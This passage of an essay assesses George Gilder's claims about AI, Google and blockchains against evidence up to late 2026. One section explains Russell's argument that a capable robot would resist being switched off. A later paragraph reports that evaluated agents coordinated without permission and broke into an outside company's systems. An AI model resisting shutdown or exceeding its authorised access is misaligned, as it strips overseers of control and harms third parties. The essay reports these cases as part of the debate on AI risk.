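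Smith is right about the danger, but the usual protection is to test a pattern on data that wasn't used to find it, and a program can do that without understanding what the pattern means. AI researchers also acknowledge diminishing returns. Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured them in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), published the same year as *Gaming AI*. With ten times as much text, the error of their language models fell by only about a fifth. Companies kept buying data and computing power because even these shrinking gains were worth a lot.

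Gilder defines the "ergodicity assumption" as the idea that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but this is determinism, not ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one example for long enough reveals the same averages as watching many examples at once. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, even though the same toss does not always land the same way.

Gilder's real concern is that a machine's picture of the world does not change when the world does. Roads are the main example. Mind Matters mentions a crash in which Tesla's Autopilot probably mistook a truck for an overpass. Kadykalo (2021), in *Artifical Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, a favourable university review of the book, adds fog, ice and animals to what yesterday's map leaves out. Cars have sensors for this reason. Waymo's driverless taxis, which were carrying paying passengers in several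 American cities by 2025, compare a detailed map with what their cameras, radar and lasers detect. Their software estimates probabilities instead of relying on the same thing happening every time. The taxis still work only in areas the company has prepared, so Gilder has a point about cars that can go anywhere.

Gilder's best argument here is that human interpretation is spread over many minds, so other people can correct one person's error, but a single system that everyone relies on will repeat its error everywhere. In an interview that Mind Matters quotes, he also said that the threat of AI, for him, is that "people worship it and defer to it". Machines can pose this danger without having minds, and the book would be stronger if Gilder had followed it up.

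### The doubts at COSM

Reviewers liked *Gaming AI* but did little to test its arguments. Kadykalo praised the arguments as well organised and agreed that AI was not close to outperforming humanity. Mats Larsson, at Investing by the Books, called the book an important contribution and hoped Gilder was right, but thought the main question was whether he was.

More searching doubts had come up a year before the book, in October 2019, at COSM, Gilder's own technology conference near Seattle. Kurzweil, speaking by video, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had started with no information about Go and could beat every human after three days. He expected machines to surpass people at all other skills in the same way. "Even the very best human is just another notch to pass," he said, according to Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*. Gilder asked when it would be possible to collect everything in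 Kurzweil's brain, and Kurzweil thought it would be in the 2030s. He had already put his late father's writings into a Google program that answers questions with passages from books, and found the results "maybe more compelling than when he was alive".

In the panel response that followed, reported in Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*, Marks compared the singularity to the homunculus, the artificial man of the alchemists. George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, objected that AlphaGo Zero had not really started from nothing, because people had to define what it would be rewarded for.

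Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned that "if we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong." He said that computers which supposedly read 100 million sentences only retrieve words, and that a program which taught itself chess in four hours had a structure designed for chess. He advised people not to "mistake a clear view for a short distance". Etzioni thought machine superintelligence was far off, whereas Gilder thinks it is impossible. In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020), Etzioni also proposed early warning signs that would change his mind, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

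### Competence without a mind

Gilder does not separate the claim that machines have no minds from the claim that they cannot surpass or threaten people. In a Wall Street Journal interview excerpted by the Busch School of Business (2018), he called the fear of such machines a "new catastrophe theory" and answered that machines can't be minds. The people he was criticising had mostly not said that machines could be minds.

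Tegmark argues in *Life 3.0* that the danger from advanced AI is competence, not malice or consciousness. Someone chased by a heat-seeking missile has no reason to care whether the missile feels anything. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was also at Asilomar, made a similar point in a reply to *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 online discussion on Edge. He worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective.

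In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot would try to prevent that, even without a fear of death or a wish to live. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, as do money, computing power and freedom from interference. More capable machines will be better at getting these things, which makes it more important that their designers specify the goal correctly. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious. Montañez's objection strengthens it, because people who define the incentives can also define them badly.

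There are still ways to resist Russell's conclusion. Designers might build machines that defer to people, or that never pursue a goal so single-mindedly, and Russell himself proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Gilder's objection would have to be that competence at open-ended tasks requires consciousness. He does believe this, since he thinks consciousness produces thinking. His theory can be tested, because if he is right, machines should keep winning at games and similar closed problems but fail at tasks that require judgement.

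### The evidence by late 2026

In the summer of 2026, Gilder still expected AI systems to fail. In *Freedom and the Future* (Gilder, 2026), a review of a book by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, he wrote that AI is blind to the "murky, multifaceted maelstrom of the actual world". His main evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 to test whether a program can learn a new rule from a few examples. He reported that language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed near zero, and that one of OpenAI's models scored about 5%.

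But Gilder's account stops just before December 2024, when Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3, after training that included some of the test's public puzzles, had scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing. Gilder could have pointed out that even the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, while Chollet's team had paid people roughly $5. Even so, the failure he cited was already a year and a half out of date. He had made a similar mistake in 2020, when he told Marks that AI was on the verge of an "Indian summer", a last warm spell before progress froze.

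The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no such winter. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch had found in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. The index is evidence against Gilder's claim to Marks that all AI is "application specific", because the same general model takes tests in many subjects. It is weaker evidence against his claim about games, because a benchmark is also a closed world, with right answers decided in advance.

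Medicine is closer to the kind of problem Gilder had in mind. Mind Matters, explaining his ergodicity argument, said that AI had done worse in medicine than in Go because "diseases don’t have to follow rules." *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) described a study in Science in which Microsoft AI's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

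A simulated patient is still partly a map, since nobody in the study had to calm a frightened child or notice that a man was hiding how much he drank. Etzioni had asked the COSM audience whether they would want a machine to deliver their diagnosis, and many people would still say no. But choosing the next question and deciding when to stop take judgement, and the system did both better than the doctors. Either this much judgement does not require consciousness, or the system is conscious and Gilder is wrong about machines in a more basic way.

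The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission and broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). This supports Tegmark and Russell's narrower point that software pursuing a task can do unauthorised harm whether or not it has a mind. It doesn't show that people could permanently lose control of such systems, which is their larger fear.

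### Jobs

The subtitle of *Gaming AI* is *Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs*. Gilder expects machines to take over routine work, which would raise productivity and free people to start businesses and invent things. In Mind Matters' *Gilder: More Tech Equals More Productivity, Not Less*, he says that most people dislike manual labour and that robots could do it more efficiently. He told Marks that AI poses no threat even to jobs.

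Past inventions have often worked this way, but only because people kept an advantage in enough other tasks. Gilder thinks creativity guarantees that advantage. But an employer pays for the design or the computer program, not the consciousness behind it, so a machine can compete for creative work without being creative in Gilder's sense. Even if machines were better at everything, people might still find work, because machines would be scarce and their owners would put them to the most valuable uses first. That would not guarantee good wages, however. Gilder himself describes the future as "more entrepreneurs and fewer workers", which offers little to workers who do not want to become entrepreneurs.

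It is too early for the evidence to settle this. In December 2026, Fortune cited Census Bureau figures showing that only about a quarter of American businesses were using AI (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Students seem less confident than Gilder. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% that autumn, Business Standard reported in October (*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*). But enrolment figures measure what students expect rather than how many programmers have lost their jobs.

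## Was Google bound to fail?

Gilder bases his business forecast on a theory of mind he attributes to Google, in which truth comes from processing all the world's data in one place. Google therefore needs everyone's data, and charging would put some people off. So "free is an imperative", Gilder writes, at least for the public, while advertisers pay for what Google learns from the data. He concludes that Google "will fail because its every major premise will fail", and that its system will be "swept away in our time (and I am seventy-eight!)". Arnold Kling quotes these passages in his review for Econlib.

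The steps fit together, but a company could take the later ones without the first. Commercial radio and television gave programmes away and sold advertising for decades without any theory of the mind. An advertiser needs to know roughly who is likely to buy, and data can help with that even if Gilder is right that no machine will ever think. Kling also noted that if human intelligence contains something computers cannot emulate, a blockchain will not supply it either. Gilder's four premises about the business therefore need separate support: free services escape price signals, people do not want advertising, central stores of data are insecure, and a new kind of computer will end the era of giant data centres.

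### Free services

Gilder told the Hoover Institution that companies learn through prices. A company that sets a price makes a guess, and customers can prove it wrong by refusing to buy. By charging nothing, Google avoids both this test and the obligations a seller owes a paying customer. Gilder calls this a return to barter, because people exchange their time and data for a service without money to measure either.

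John Tamny, who says no living writer quotes Gilder more often than he does, argues in RealClearMarkets' *George Gilder's 'Life After Google' Disappoints* that Gilder took the high-minded talk of Google's executives too seriously. Tamny thinks the talk hides a strong interest in profit, and that Google's investors care about earnings even if its staff do not. Google also sees plenty of prices, because advertisers bid against one another for places beside search results. They usually pay only when somebody clicks, so Google soon learns from falling bids that something is wrong. But these prices show what advertisers want, and Kling agrees with Gilder that people who don't pay for software have little influence over its design.

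Kling's main objection is that charging for digital goods wastes some of their value. Suppose a program costs $10 million to write and almost nothing to copy. If a million people pay $10 each, the company recovers its costs, but it turns away everyone who would have paid only $5, even though serving them would have cost almost nothing. Advertising avoids this loss, though Kling concedes that it has obvious flaws. Subscriptions may be better, but the most successful ones, such as Amazon Prime, bundle so many things that they also blur the price signals Gilder values. Blockchains might make tiny payments easier to collect, but Kling doubts that such payments would solve the problem, since even a small price is above the cost of another copy.

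Gilder has become kinder to free services. In his 2026 review of Frey's book, he complains that national accounts miss the value of free innovations such as Wikipedia and the teaching site Khan Academy. He prefers to measure progress by "time prices", the hours a typical worker must work to afford something. By that measure a free search engine is the best possible bargain, because its time price is zero. Gilder could answer that Google, unlike Wikipedia, shows users advertisements in return for its service, but then his complaint is about advertising rather than the price.

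### Advertising

Gilder calls phone advertisements "minuses". He told the Hoover Institution that people click on only 0.06% of them and that about half of those clicks are mistakes, which leaves about three wanted advertisements in every 10,000. He called this a catastrophe and "not a viable business".

A business can be viable with a low click rate. Showing an advertisement costs very little, and advertisers who know that half the clicks are accidental can bid less for each one. Google also makes most of its money from search advertisements, which people may welcome when they are looking for something like a plumber. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's search business brought in $161 billion of its $212 billion in advertising revenue, according to a summary of Alphabet's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). Advertisements on other companies' sites brought in only $22 billion.

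Those outside placements are declining, which fits Gilder's view. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Google showed 14% fewer ads on partner sites in the third quarter of 2026. But paid clicks rose 8% and the average cost per click rose 4%, which together imply about 12% more revenue. Gilder also expected shoppers to bypass Google and search on Amazon, where they buy things with money. Gerard points out that Amazon also sells a lot of advertising.

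### Security

The premise about security has aged better. People prove who they are online by giving companies their passwords, PINs and mothers' maiden names. A thief who breaks into one company's records can steal millions of identities. Tony Daniel, in his favourable review for The Federalist, agrees that the internet began "without much of an immune system".

Gilder wants to replace passwords with pairs of keys. Each person keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. When someone logs in, their device uses the private key to sign a new message from the website. The site can check the signature with the public key but cannot work out the private key from it, so the site holds no login secret for hackers to steal.

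This works well, and since 2023 Google has let people sign in with passkeys, which use this kind of key pair. Gilder was right about passwords, but passkeys do not need a blockchain, and Google still holds the mail and search history of the people who use them. He was wrong to suggest that free services have little to protect because nobody steals what is free. A thief who gets into somebody's free email account can often reset the passwords for that person's other accounts.

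Kling suspected that the underlying problem was "human weaknesses and desires" more than the design of the network. In one example from cryptocurrency, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 by tricking the people who held the keys into approving the transfer.

### Bell's Law

Gordon Bell, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, observed that a new class of computer appears about every ten years. Gilder explains this by Moore's law. Computing power per dollar grows about a hundredfold in a decade if it doubles every eighteen months, and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year. Designs that suited the old prices then stop making sense. Gilder had welcomed cloud computing in *Wired* in 2006, so by 2018, more than a decade later, he thought it was due to be replaced. He visited Google's data centre at The Dalles in Oregon, which gets cheap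 power from a dam and cooling water from the river, and compared it to the abandoned aluminium plants nearby.

Arthur Herman put Bell's Law at the centre of his favourable article in National Review, which Mind Matters quotes. The law is probably the best support for Gilder's forecast, because it has precedents and does not rely on Gödel or on any view of consciousness. Minicomputers took business from mainframes, and personal computers then ruined most of the companies that made minicomputers, including Bell's own employer, which Compaq bought in 1998.

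But a new class of computer can also increase demand for an older one. Smartphones increased demand for data centres, where much of the computing for phones is done, and AI has increased it even more. Gerard accepts that every technology levels off eventually and that Google's may be doing so, but he objects that Gilder never shows why this should lead to collapse.

Gilder was right that power and cooling would limit the size of a single site. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest groups of AI chips are outgrowing individual data centres because of these limits. Google and its suppliers have responded by linking sites in different regions so they can work together. This spreads the machines over a wider area, but one company still controls them.

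### The cryptocosm

Gilder expected blockchains to provide the next architecture. Blockchains are records that are hard to alter because each block of entries contains a short code calculated from the contents of the previous block. If someone changes an old entry, the code calculated from its block no longer matches the one stored in the next block. A forger would also have to overcome the rest of the network.

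In the cryptocosm, people would use such records for identity, property and payments. Programs called smart contracts would carry out their agreements automatically. People would also rent out their idle computers and phones, which Gilder calls "sky computing". The attraction, as Daniel explains well, is that strangers who can trust the record no longer need a large company to act as a middleman and take a cut. He thought that Amazon's and Google's cloud servers might become obsolete within a few years, or even months.

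Tamny finished the book "still unclear" about what a blockchain is and why it excites so many people. Gerard, who understands blockchains, is more critical. He notes that Gilder describes Google's difficulties with growth at length but never mentions that public blockchains have worse ones. In a simple open blockchain, every computer that keeps a full copy checks every transaction, so adding computers makes the record safer but not faster. Bitcoin handles about seven transactions a second. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, or about 160,000 a second.

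The comparison is a little unfair, since a decentralised search engine would not have to put each search on a blockchain. Designers have moved much of the work off the blockchain, but users then have to trust whoever does it. Gerard thinks this is how middlemen return. He writes that a few large operators dominated the computing behind bitcoin by 2014, and that most practical use of Ethereum, the best-known platform for smart contracts, came to depend on one company's network.

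Gilder was especially hopeful about initial coin offerings, in which new companies sell digital tokens to the public instead of shares. He told the Hoover Institution that these offerings had raised $20 billion in less than a year and had "pretty much solved" the shortage of companies going public. Gerard replies that the offerings were full of fraud and the market collapsed after American regulators acted.

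Three of the projects that Gilder or Daniel admired show how far the cryptocosm got:

- Blockstack promised a parallel internet on which people would own their data. It changed its name to Stacks and became a platform for smart contracts linked to bitcoin. Gerard describes its best-known use, a set of local currencies that included MiamiCoin, which lost most of its value within months.
- Brave, a web browser, blocks other companies' advertisements and pays people in tokens for looking at its own. It has done best of the three, with about 100 million monthly users by late 2025. Google's Chrome has billions, and Brave is built on Chromium, the open-source code that Google publishes for free.
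- Golem, which Daniel's review calls "Goblin", lets people rent one another's spare computing power. It launched in 2018 with 3D rendering, a job that splits easily into separate pieces. It has not become a serious rival to the cloud companies. Training a large AI model is much harder to spread over home computers, because the machines must constantly exchange results over very fast connections.

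Bitcoin has been a much better investment than its critics expected. It cost about $7,000 when Gilder spoke to the Hoover Institution in August 2018 and passed $100,000 in December 2024. But a currency that can rise this much is a poor measure of value, as Tamny had already objected, and its rise has not weakened Google's dominance of search.

### Alphabet's record since 2018

On the day of that interview, Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $870 billion. East Money (2026), a Chinese financial site, reported a share price of $293.09 on 28 October 2026, after disappointing results had lowered it by almost 10% in a few hours. With about 12 billion shares, Alphabet was still worth roughly $3.5 trillion, four times as much as in 2018.

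Google earned about $116 billion from advertising in the whole of 2018, little more than half of what it earned in the first nine months of 2025. Growth almost stopped for a while in 2022, but sales recovered. RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Results Miss Street View As YouTube Ad Revenues Drop* gives advertising revenue of $54.5 billion for the third quarter of that year, only 2.5% more than a year earlier.

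Google also benefited from the technology that Gilder thought would ruin it. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its Gemini models are among the strongest available to the public. The Gemini app has a billion users, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, doubled its revenue in a year to about $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). That is about a quarter of Alphabet's revenue, up from 4% in 2018. So Alphabet now earns much more from customers who pay for what they use, as Gilder said a healthy company should, and it serves them from giant data centres.

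These data centres have become very expensive. Alphabet's capital spending was about $25 billion in 2018. Ifeng reports that the company plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. In *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Rijo (2026) calculates that capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of Alphabet's operating cash flow. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt notes. It has also made commitments worth $1.08 trillion, some of which run past 2031.

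Gilder can fairly cite these figures in his support. If customers want less computing than Alphabet expects, it will own many data centres like the aluminium plants he describes. But for now Alphabet has the opposite problem from the one he predicted, because it is building data centres faster than it can pay for them with its own cash.

AI also puts pressure on search, because a chatbot can answer a question without showing a page of links and advertisements. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) attributes the fall in Alphabet's shares to a revenue shortfall caused by search. Search revenue grew by 12% to $63.4 billion, but analysts had expected $65 billion. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the previous five years, according to Ifeng. If chatbots eventually take Google's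 business, the winners will probably be companies such as OpenAI, which run a more ambitious version of Google's own system, with very large models in very large data centres.

Tamny thought it was safe to predict Google's decline, because the most valuable companies always lose their place eventually. General Electric, for example, was the most valuable company in America when the century began. Gilder, who turned 87 in November 2026, made a bolder forecast, because he said why Google would fail and that he would live to see it.

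### From blockchains to wafers

Gilder still expects the giant data centre to disappear, but he now expects a different replacement. *The Microchip Era Is About to End* (Gilder, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, starts with how manufacturers make chips. A machine projects each chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer about 12 inches across. The optics limit each pattern to about 800 square millimetres, so engineers must divide a large AI task among many chips, which spend time and energy passing data to one another.

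The Californian company Cerebras avoids much of this by using almost the whole wafer as a single processor, with four trillion transistors and the memory built in. Gilder writes that Cerebras has combined sixteen of these, reducing a data centre to "a small box with 64 trillion transistors". He expects such boxes to replace "vast energy-hogging structures".

By the numbers in Gilder's article, the box is far from matching a large data centre. He says that Nvidia's latest chips have up to 208 billion transistors each, so the box has as many transistors as about 300 of these chips. He puts Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, at an estimated one million Nvidia chips. If all of them were the latest kind, matching their transistor count would take more than 3,000 boxes. Transistor counts are a crude guide to performance, and a wafer does save time on moving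 data, but it would need an enormous advantage to make up the difference.

Wafer-scale processors could succeed without making data centres any smaller. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, far more than any small box could use. Companies tend to buy more computing when it becomes cheaper, so one that can fit the work of 300 chips in a box may fill a hall with boxes.

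Gilder was more cautious about timing at COSM in November 2025. Mind Matters reports that he predicted wafers would eventually affect the economy as much as smartphones, saying "Everybody will have it". But he conceded that the existing chip industry was enormously successful and would be hard to abandon. He also said that AI would produce "all sorts of surprising outcomes", although he had told the Hoover Institution seven years earlier that a surprise from a machine was a breakdown. He may have meant that people would produce the surprises with AI's help, since he added that AI "enhances us".

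The programme for the next conference, COSM's *2026 Agenda*, scheduled Gilder to speak on 18 November under the title "Beyond Chips". The next speaker was to be the president of Multibeam, whose wafer-printing machines Gilder had praised in The Wall Street Journal. A session later that day was to cover the cost of AI data centres and whether their work could be distributed. None of the session titles mentions blockchain.
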